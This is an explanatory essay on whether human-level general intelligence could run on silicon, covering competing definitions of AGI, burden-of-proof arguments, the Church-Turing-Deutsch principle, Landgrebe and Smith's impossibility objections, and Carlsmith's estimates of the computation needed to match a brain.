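# Is human-level general intelligence in silicon possible, and who has to prove it?

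## What is being asked, and what terms does the debate use?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across many kinds of cognitive task, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that has this ability at about the human level. People have asked whether such a machine could run on silicon, meaning digital computers made of electronic chips rather than living tissue, for about as long as computers have existed. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing judged the question "Can machines think?" too vague to answer and proposed replacing it with an imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Today some researchers think a computer could match human general intelligence, some think no computer ever will, and some think one already has.

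Much of the debate is over which side has to prove its claim. Jobst Landgrebe, who works in the AI industry, and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible, because nobody can adequately model a system as complex as the brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objected that they claim a mathematical impossibility without supplying a mathematical proof. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a later defence of the impossibility thesis, puts the burden of proof on AGI's proponents. It says that their usual argument "establishes nothing", namely that brains are physical, that physical systems are computable, and that a computer can therefore do whatever a brain does. A writer at the opinion site Mind Matters (2024) complained that belief in "true AI" looks impossible to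 refute, since a believer can answer every failure by saying that nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

The two sides are often arguing about different claims. Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith show, at most, that today's mathematical techniques are not enough. He defends the possibility that some other technique would work, so both sides could be right.

### Five claims and their denials

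| Claim about AGI on silicon | What it asserts | Its denial |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | Neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out | Logic or a law of nature rules it out |
| Possible in practice | People could build it with methods, computing power and data that they could actually obtain | Some necessary method, amount of computing power or body of data is out of reach |
| Likely by some date | Someone will probably build it before a stated year | Probably nobody will build it before that year |
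| Inevitable | Someone will build it sooner or later, whatever people decide | People may never build it, because they fail or because they choose not to |
| Already here | At least one existing machine has it | No existing machine has it |

If AGI is already here, it is possible in practice, and if it is possible in practice, it is possible in principle, but the reverse does not follow. A proof that AGI is physically impossible would refute all five claims, while showing that no existing machine qualifies would refute only the claim that AGI is already here. It is easy to argue for one claim and then draw a conclusion about another. Someone with good reasons to think AGI is possible in principle might start predicting the year it will arrive, and a sceptic who finds a chatbot making a silly mistake might conclude that AGI will never exist.

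Landgrebe and Smith compare building AGI to building a perpetual motion machine. The AGI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel had already rejected that comparison in 2007. They wrote that known physics strongly implies that perpetual motion is impossible, whereas nothing in known science counts against AGI, which is "merely an engineering problem", though a very hard one. Rapaport argues that "cannot" has two meanings here. It may mean that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method could exist. Only the second meaning contradicts the claim that AGI is possible in principle, and he thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first.

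Refuting a proof that AGI is impossible does not show that AGI is inevitable. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) replies to a paper whose abstract claims to prove that no feasible amount of computation could produce AGI through learning. The reply identifies a flaw in that proof but also states that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

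Predicted dates for human-level AI depend heavily on how it is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys that predate the latest systems. The median date was 2047 for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, experts did not expect a 50% chance until 2116.

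The claim that AGI is already here became front-page news in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Months earlier, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that previous announcements of this kind depended on redefining the term.

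### Four standards for AGI

They have a point about the term, though no definition is authoritative. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the Astra launch. Part of the trouble is that the term mixes two separate scales, generality and level of ability. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates them: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Four standards combine the two scales in different ways.

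The most abstract comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. For Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment answers each action with a new observation and a reward, a number that tells the agent how well it is doing. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices and changes its guess. The full score adds up the agent's results over all environments that a computer could simulate (with a cap on total reward):

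Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most, but every environment counts for something. The definition is deliberately neutral between silicon and neurons. Two features make it hard to use for judging whether a machine has reached human level. No algorithm can compute K in general, so the measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes. The score is also continuous, and the definition sets no threshold for human-level intelligence.

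The OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of founding principles, sets a threshold for AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system must be broadly capable and work without someone directing each step. This ties AGI to who does the work, which people can observe. But the definition does not specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, or how much physical labour counts.

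*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory, vision and speed, each worth 10 per cent of the total. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists drew up from more than a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and his colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90 per cent but had no long-term memory would still have a form of amnesia. They also distinguish their standard from economic ones, because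 a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) ask for much more. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, they make human conversation "in its full generality" a necessary condition. The machine must handle an open-ended variety of topics, and the person must not have to make special allowances for talking to a machine. They stay this close to the human case because they think looser definitions include too much. They point out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons qualifies because it can reproduce in a compost heap. A graded measure like Legg and Hutter's can accommodate this case by giving the worm a very low score. By their 2023 book, Landgrebe and Smith had tightened the requirement to a software emulation of the human neurocognitive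 system, warning that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that replaces people in complex natural settings.

Rapaport doubts that anyone building AGI is aiming for perfect emulation. People's abilities vary, so a machine would only have to perform somewhere within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport argues that human drivers crash too, so the test should be whether the machine has fewer serious accidents than they do. This seems to be the right reading of "human-level". If so, a sound argument against perfect emulation could still fail to show that a machine can't meet the other three standards.

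The same machine can therefore be AGI or not, depending on the standard used. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig said in 2023 that current language models were AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. GPT-4, one of that year's models, reached barely a quarter of the mark set by Hendrycks and his co-authors. The verdict on GPT-6 Astra also depends on the standard. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports its scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test that drops a system into unfamiliar game-like settings without instructions. It scored 99.9 per cent when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 per cent under the standard rules, which remove that reasoning. Someone who cares about coping with new environments has reason to be impressed. But it scored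 only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of multi-step workflows, so someone applying the Charter has reason to wait before calling it AGI.

Aguilera Briones tested this more systematically. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a profile of mental abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not support it. The economic definitions could not be applied without evidence that machines had replaced workers. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exact pattern deserves some caution.

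### Are people general?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the "G" in AGI is a mistake, because human intelligence is "nowhere near general". He imagines a surgeon cutting an infant's optic nerve, which carries about a million fibres from each eye, and inserting a device that scrambles the fibres in a fixed random order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

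Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, bases a definition on such cases. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People don't meet this standard, because narrow AI systems can already estimate a person's age and sex from an image of the retina, which he thinks no unaided human could learn to do. By his definition, AGI is far above human-level AI and amounts to superintelligence. Someone could then deny that AGI exists, as LeCun does, and still accept that machines might match people. Most of the debate uses "AGI" to mean human-level AI. The limits of human generality make that standard slightly easier to meet, because a machine can also have blind spots and still qualify.

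### Intelligence and consciousness

All four standards concern what a system can do. Whether it is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be the system, is a separate question. Legg and Hutter say that consciousness and understanding matter to their measure only so far as they affect performance. Landgrebe and Smith, who agree with them on little else, also set consciousness aside and ask only whether machines can interpret complex texts and hold a conversation. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues for withholding judgement on whether machines are conscious, which is compatible with being confident about their abilities. The two questions are connected only if someone argues that a machine must be conscious to perform at the human level.

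### Burden of proof, null hypothesis and prior

A burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence or argument for a claim. According to *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020), a party that carries the burden and does not meet it fails to establish the claim. This does not show that the claim is false. Lawyers distinguish a burden of production, which requires enough evidence to establish a claim if nobody argues back, from a burden of persuasion, which requires an argument that still convinces after the other side has replied. Someone who observes that brains are physical systems may have met the burden of production for "AGI is possible in principle" but not yet the burden of persuasion. Who should carry which burden depends on which of the five claims is in dispute.

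In statistics, a null hypothesis is the hypothesis that a test tries to reject. In a drug trial, it is usually that the drug has no effect. Statisticians calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data, and reject the null hypothesis if that would be very rare. Failing to reject it does not show that the drug is useless, because even a good drug can fail a test with ten patients. In debates, people use the term loosely to mean the assumption that stands until evidence overturns it. Either "machines cannot do what people do" or "there is nothing special about neurons" could serve as this assumption, and choosing between them takes an argument.

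A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. It can reflect everything the person already knew. Someone can put the chance of AGI by some year at 30 per cent and revise that figure as evidence comes in, without having to pick a default position and defend it.

Bayes's rule gives the size of the move. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

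new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the forecast gave a 20 per cent chance of rain overnight, or odds of 1 to 4, and in the morning the pavement is wet. The pavement is wet after 90 per cent of rainy nights and 15 per cent of dry ones, perhaps because of a leaking hydrant. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 15, or 6. Multiplying the original odds by 6 gives 6 to 4, or a 60 per cent chance of rain. If a street-cleaning truck soaked the pavement every night, the ratio would be 1, and seeing the pavement wet should not change anyone's estimate. Someone in a desert town who started from odds of 1 to 99 could accept the ratio of 6 and still put the chance of rain at only about 6 per cent.

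## Does the physical nature of the brain show that a computer could match it?

The human brain is the one thing that everyone agrees has general intelligence at the human level. The best-known argument that silicon could have it too starts there and runs in five steps:

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. Brains are physical systems.
3. A computer can calculate the physics that matters to a brain's behaviour, as accurately as the behaviour requires.
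4. So some program would reproduce that behaviour, responding to the world as a person would.
5. Any universal computer with enough memory and time can run the program, whatever its material.

The first step is true almost by definition, since "human level" means the level that people reach. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith attribute intelligence to the whole human organism in its natural and social environment, not to the brain alone. Their view makes the system larger, but bodies and surroundings are physical too.

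Few people in this debate deny that brains are physical. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, observes that every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. A dualist could reply that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this kind, though he does not think the matter is entirely settled. Landgrebe and Smith do not appeal to dualism and call their position a version of strict materialism. Most of the dispute is therefore about computation.

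### What a person following rules can compute

The Church-Turing thesis, which dates from the 1930s, does not show that a computer can simulate the brain, because it is not about brains or about physical systems in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives this reason for rejecting an inference by the philosopher John Searle, a well-known critic of AI. Searle wrote in 1992 that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations, and that this follows trivially from "Church's thesis".

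The Church-Turing thesis is about what a person can calculate by following rules. When Turing and the logician Alonzo Church put forward their versions in 1936, "computer" was a job title, and thousands of clerks did calculations by hand for businesses and governments. A method is *effective* if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and can be carried out by a clerk with only paper and pencil and no insight. Long division is an example. Turing described an imaginary machine that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. The thesis is that a machine of this kind can carry out every effective method. Turing also showed that a single universal machine can imitate any of the others if its tape holds a description of that machine. Modern programmable computers work on the same principle.

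Logicians accept the Church-Turing thesis partly because several independent attempts to define "effective method" precisely all picked out the same calculations. But no Turing machine can answer certain well-defined questions in every case, such as whether a given program will ever stop running. If something in the brain depended on the answers to such questions, no Turing machine could simulate the brain. The Church-Turing thesis could still be true, because no clerk could calculate the answers either. The argument from the physical brain therefore needs a claim about physics.

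### Deutsch's physical principle

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This is now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. To be perfect, a simulation must give results that are statistically indistinguishable from the system's whenever the computer and the system are prepared and measured in corresponding ways.

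An ordinary digital computer does not meet that requirement in classical physics. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a pendulum has more possible positions than a digital computer has possible inputs, and the computer can only approximate its motion. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, whose memory can hold combinations of 0 and 1 as well as plain 0s and 1s. He showed that it could perfectly simulate any real system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means that measurements could tell apart only a limited number of the system's states.

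Deutsch's proof relies on the fact that no real object can be completely isolated, so random disturbances from outside, such as heat, always blur its behaviour. His computer can reproduce certain behaviours exactly, and it can use random numbers to blend them in various proportions. Every blurred behaviour is one of these blends, much as every point inside a triangle is a weighted average of the corners. A perfectly isolated system would have no blur, and the computer could only approximate it, though as closely as anyone liked.

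To support the idea that real systems have finitely many states, Deutsch cited the theory of black holes. If that theory is right, a region enclosed by a surface of area A has at most

N = exp(Ac³ / 4ħG)

distinguishable states, where c is the speed of light, G is the gravitational constant and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. For a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, roughly the size of a head, N has more than 10^67 digits. That is an absurdly large number, but a finite one.

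Deutsch presented his principle as an empirical claim, similar in status to the conservation of energy, and said that whether it holds in nature "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. He thought the little they knew seemed to support it.

Silicon needs a slightly different claim, because a silicon chip is not a quantum computer. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) discuss one that fits, which is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen degree of accuracy. They regard this as an open question and describe possible counterexamples. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the standard equation for waves in three dimensions can lead from a computable starting state to behaviour that no Turing machine can calculate. Nobody knows whether such starting states can physically occur. In a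 more exotic example, a computer stays on Earth while its user flies into a rotating black hole. Time passes differently for the two, so the user can learn the outcome of an endless calculation within an hour. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on non-computable quantum processes.

Copeland and Shagrir also consider a stronger thesis, that a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of every physical system's behaviour. They know of "not a shred of evidence" that this is false in the actual universe, though they think it would be premature to call it true. Anything that refuted the version about simulation would also refute the stronger thesis, so they know of no evidence against either. The argument about brains relies on a weaker claim than either thesis, since it would still hold if an uncomputable process were discovered in a distant black hole.

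### Turing's case and Chalmers's emulation argument

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) argues for machine intelligence without relying on a simulation of atoms. Turing explained that a digital computer is meant to carry out any operation that a human computer could. With enough storage and speed, it can also imitate any discrete-state machine, a device that jumps from one distinct state to another, as a light switch does. He admitted that the nervous system is not such a device, but argued that an interrogator in the imitation game could not exploit the difference because a digital computer can give close enough answers. Some critics objected that no set of laws governs how people behave, but Turing replied that we could never say "we have searched enough" and conclude that there are no such laws.

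Chalmers makes a positive argument from the brain, which he calls the emulation argument. By emulation he means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. His premises are that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long (within centuries), and that an emulation of it would be an AI of at least human level. He concludes that there will be such an AI before long, unless something like a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it.

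That conclusion goes well beyond possibility in principle, and the additional claim rests mostly on the premise about capacity. Chalmers gives two arguments for that premise. The first, which is close to Deutsch's principle, is that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes. The second is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no obvious limit. Only the second bears on "within centuries", and it is an extrapolation from progress so far.

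Chalmers replies to Penrose that an artificial intelligence need not be a conventional computer. If brains exploit special quantum processes, engineers could build devices that exploit them too. This reply defends artificial intelligence in general but not in silicon, so Penrose's objection to a digital computer matching the brain still needs a different answer.

### Does the material matter?

The last step of the argument relies on the idea, which philosophers call substrate independence, that what a program computes does not depend on the material of the machine running it. A chess program chooses the same moves on a new laptop as on a room-sized valve computer, provided both run it correctly. Nobody disputes this about chess programs, but it is more controversial for minds, because a simulated brain might not think, just as a simulated storm does not get anyone wet.

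Rapaport replies that an emulation can sometimes be the real thing, particularly when the original process consists of handling information. For example, a simulated multiplication gives a real product. If general intelligence means performance, a simulated brain connected to a keyboard or a robot body would give the same answers and make the same movements as a living one. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block have argued that a system could do all this and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets their objection aside by defining intelligence as behaviour and dispositions to behave, which agrees with the performance-based standards for AGI. The view that minds need living matter would be a reason to doubt a computer's performance only if living matter did something useful that no program could reproduce.

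Speed, however, does depend on the machine, and "enough memory and time" could mean an impractical amount of either. A computer that needed a year to simulate one second of brain activity would eventually produce the right reply to a question, but it could not hold a conversation or catch a ball.

### Three objections from Landgrebe and Smith

In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith attacked the argument in its quantum form. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system changes over a time t according to the operator

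U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

Here H, the Hamiltonian, is a mathematical description of the system's energy, including the forces between its parts. Applying U(t) to the system's current state gives its state after time t. Someone who knew H and the starting state of a brain could in theory use a large enough quantum computer to calculate what the brain would do next.

Landgrebe and Smith point out that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture, and that modern physics provides only very incomplete models of nature, which with small exceptions suit only artificial or highly idealised settings. Deutsch agrees that the principle is unproved, so the argument does not prove that AGI is possible. But an unproved principle can still be well supported, and the argument needs only a weaker claim, that a computer can simulate the brain down to the level at which details affect intelligent behaviour.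 Even if the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane were an uncomputable number, a computer could store its first ten decimal places, and random fluctuations in the cell would swamp the rest. An uncomputable process would block the argument only if its effects were large enough to stand out from the brain's own noise. Penrose thinks such a process exists, but Landgrebe and Smith do not rely on one.

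Their second objection is that nobody could obtain the model. A brain contains roughly 10^26 interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Nobody has the equations for such a system or could measure its starting state. Their case depends mostly on this objection, because they say outright that they do not claim a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known. They also accept that their view is compatible with simulability in principle. In effect, they deny that AGI is possible in practice, although their stated conclusion is that no machine will ever achieve it.

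Quantum mechanics does not allow a complete measurement of a single system's unknown state, so a particular person's brain could not be copied exactly. But a human-level machine need not copy anyone in particular. As Rapaport says, there is no generic brain. Any healthy brain would do as a model, including one that nobody has ever had. The exact position of every molecule could not matter much either. Molecules jostle constantly at body temperature, so a brain never returns to the same microscopic state, yet people still remember their own names.

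The brain's tolerance of noise has limits, though. Landgrebe and Smith observe that even partial disturbances, such as intoxication, impair the brain, and they conclude that intelligent behaviour requires the entire system to function. Unlike random noise, a drug can push many cells in the same direction at once, so its effects do not average out. A simulation with a wrong equation for one type of cell would make the same mistake in every cell of that type, and the result might resemble a drugged brain more than a noisy one. The brain's tolerance of noise therefore means that a simulation does not need an exact starting state, but it still needs roughly correct equations.

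People may also be able to match the brain without writing down its equations. Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence with no foresight and no theory of the brain, so people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. He admits that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that machine learning cannot supply the missing model either, because the processes involved are non-ergodic, meaning that what happens along one history need not reflect the average over all possible histories.

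Their third objection rests on the same idea. Even an exact simulation of one brain, they argue, would reproduce only one trajectory, or history, of a non-ergodic system. It would not be a predictive model of an open environment, so it would leave the problem of forecasting unsolved.

This objection seems the weakest of the three. A person also lives through only one history and has no predictive model of everything that might happen. Landgrebe and Smith themselves define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond suitably to situations it has not prepared for. An exact simulation would have that ability too, because it would calculate a response to whatever input arrived, including input that the original brain never received. A recording, by contrast, plays the same way whatever happens around it.

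An inexact simulation of a brain would soon drift away from the original. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith treat this as fatal, because the results of an approximate model "deviate exponentially from reality". The drift would prevent a simulation from predicting what a particular person will say next Tuesday, but it matters much less if the aim is a machine that says something sensible. A weather simulation that runs for a year gets the weather wrong on almost every day, but it can still produce realistic storms and seasons. A brain simulation would have to stay within the range of healthy human behaviour, which again depends on having roughly the right equations.

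### How much detail would a silicon brain need?

The requirement of "enough memory" raises a further difficulty for silicon. The most direct way to simulate n interacting quantum particles on an ordinary computer is to store 2^n numbers, even if each particle has only two basic states. For 300 particles, that is already more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a brain has 10^26 particles. An ordinary computer could do this calculation only in the mathematical sense, which allows unlimited memory. The laws of nature would seem to rule out this method in a universe with limited matter.

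Cleverer methods need far less memory for many physical systems, and a quantum computer would avoid much of the problem. But the case for silicon depends mainly on whether a coarser description of the brain is enough. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which someone flying a hot-air balloon does not need to track every atom of the gas. Temperature and pressure are more useful, and most of the atomic detail would only get in the way. Brains may allow a similar shortcut, since any signal that guides behaviour has to survive the random motion of molecules. Two healthy people can also both follow a recipe even though their brains differ in nearly every microscopic detail. So a program could plausibly ignore most of the molecular detail, but this does not settle whether it should represent whole nerve cells, parts of cells or something finer.

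The argument therefore gives good reason, short of proof, to think that AGI on silicon is possible in principle. Someone who accepts that brains are physical but denies this conclusion has to hold that the brain's performance depends on some physical feature that no program on a physically possible computer could reproduce. Nobody has yet identified such a feature. The argument implies that a suitable program exists, but not how to find it or what resources it would require, so all five steps could be true even if people never managed to write it.

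## How hard would it be in practice to match a brain?

A program that matched the brain would be of little use if running it took more computing power than anyone could build. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and tried to estimate how much it would take, in work for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) assumes that a powerful enough computer could do any cognitive task the brain can do, and asks how powerful it would have to be. He counts floating-point operations, each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation.

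He was looking for an amount that would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. That many bricks will be enough, but a better design might need fewer.

### Counting synapses and spikes

Neurons signal to each other with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A spike travels to the cell's synapses, the junctions where it can affect other neurons. Carlsmith's main method assumes that a process inside a cell matters to performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends out. A model could then leave out most of the cell's chemistry and still do the cell's job. The calculation for synapses multiplies three numbers:

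operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith estimates that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, and allows 1 to 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. Multiplying the three low figures gives 10^13 operations per second, and multiplying the three high figures gives 10^17.

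The spike rate used here is lower than many earlier estimates assumed. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but energy use probably keeps the average far lower. By one calculation that Carlsmith cites, an average of just 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The figure of one operation per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which each spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can do with one addition. The allowance of up to 100 covers complications, such as the way the effect of a spike builds up and fades.

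The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith budgets 100 to 1,000,000 operations per second for each of about 10^11 neurons, which again gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17. The top of that range is roughly enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the range too, though he is less sure of that.

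The computation required could be much higher. A simulation that updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, needs 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, and each update may take several operations. Carlsmith also discusses an artificial neural network that other researchers trained to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron. If every neuron needed that much computation, the brain would need about 10^21 operations per second. The total could also be lower, because many neurons may duplicate each other's work, which would make it unnecessary to model each one.

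Experts disagree partly because some start with simple models that have had some success and want a reason to add detail, while others start with the full biological complexity and want a reason to leave any of it out. Carlsmith points out that neuroscience is too immature to satisfy people on either side who hold strong views and demand proof that they are wrong. He asks instead how someone who had to bet today should bet.

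He also tried other methods, and Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives these results:

| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | Operations per second for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses and spikes | Model the signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, simple model | Cost of detecting edges and motion, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, neural networks | Cost of networks that predict the retina's output, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 |
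| Visual cortex | Cost of a network that classifies images, scaled up | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication | Signal traffic in the brain, converted at the ratio found in supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy | Most standard operations an ideal computer could do on the brain's 20 watts | About 7 × 10^21 |

The visual cortex estimate shows how rough these checks are. An efficient network needs about 10^9 operations to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the starting figure is 10^10 operations per second. Carlsmith then makes two assumptions that he calls "very made-up". In his middle case, he multiplies the figure by 100 because such networks fall short of human vision, and he assumes that the task occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 operations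 per second.

The energy figure relies on Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The figure is not a strict upper limit, because the brain may not work through anything like a computer's standard operations, but Carlsmith doubts that the requirement is higher. Overall, he thinks 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

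### Chips and training runs

In 2020 a V100, then a common AI chip, cost about $10,000 and could perform up to 10^14 operations per second, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure. Nvidia's B200, which AI companies were using widely in 2026, is rated at about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, which Carlsmith guesses is precise enough for synapses. At that rating, one B200 exceeds his central figure, and about two dozen would reach the top of his main range. Reaching 10^21 would take more than 200,000 of them, which would require a very large data centre but is physically possible.

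Training takes far more computation than running the finished system. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needed about 10^10 operations to label a picture and 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Developers rarely publish figures for their largest training runs, but outsiders estimate that the biggest of 2025 used around 5 × 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 B200s could do that in about a month at 40 per cent of its rated speed.

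A person's first 30 years, enough time to grow up and learn a profession, last about 10^9 seconds. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 operations per second, matching a brain for that long would take 10^24 operations. AI developers already use more than that, since a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations is about 500 times larger. The same run would be five times larger than needed if matching a brain took 10^17 operations per second, but 2,000 times too small if it took 10^21.

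Matching a brain would take memory and communication as well as arithmetic. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) points out that storing one strength for each of 10^15 synapses would take about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. A B200 has less than 200 gigabytes of fast memory, so a simulation that kept every synapse in fast memory would need more than 5,000 chips, even if one chip could handle the arithmetic. The chips would then have to exchange signals fast enough that they didn't sit idle waiting for them. Carlsmith's figures assume adequate memory and communication, and he says they aren't enough on their own to tell whether a particular computer could do the job.

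The bigger obstacle is software. A fast enough computer still needs the right program to be intelligent, and studying the brain may not reveal that program. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor. They could observe and alter any part of it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They found interesting patterns, but the methods did not explain how the chip processed information.

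Machine learning avoids some of this difficulty because training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. But we can't predict from Carlsmith's numbers which abilities a given amount of training will produce. A child also starts with a brain already shaped by evolution, so 30 years of experience is only part of what it takes to produce an adult mind.

### Does evolution show that the program can be found?

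Chalmers argues that if evolution, a blind process, could produce general intelligence, engineers with foresight should be able to find a program for it too. Engineers can also select for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favours it only when it helps an animal leave more offspring.

The existence of humans may be no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because people could only have found themselves on a planet where it had evolved. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call this an observation selection effect in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Suppose that intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in ten. Anyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves will live on a planet where it did. The same is true if it evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion trillion, in a universe big enough to contain many such planets. If both theories predict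 the same observation, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the observation doesn't favor either theory.

The calculation above gets a ratio of 1 by treating a person as a random member of whatever observers exist. On a rival view, a person's existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. That view favours easy evolution, which would fill the universe with far more observers. Philosophers have not settled which view is right, so evidence that doesn't depend on the answer would be better.

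Other animals provide some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Observers will always find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but this selection effect doesn't explain why octopuses did. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was something like a flatworm, and the two lines have evolved separately for more than half a billion years. If getting from a flatworm's nervous system to clever problem-solving required a freak accident, it would be very surprising for it to have happened twice on one planet. Crows and elephants are weaker evidence because they share more recent ancestors, and more of their brain plan, with people.

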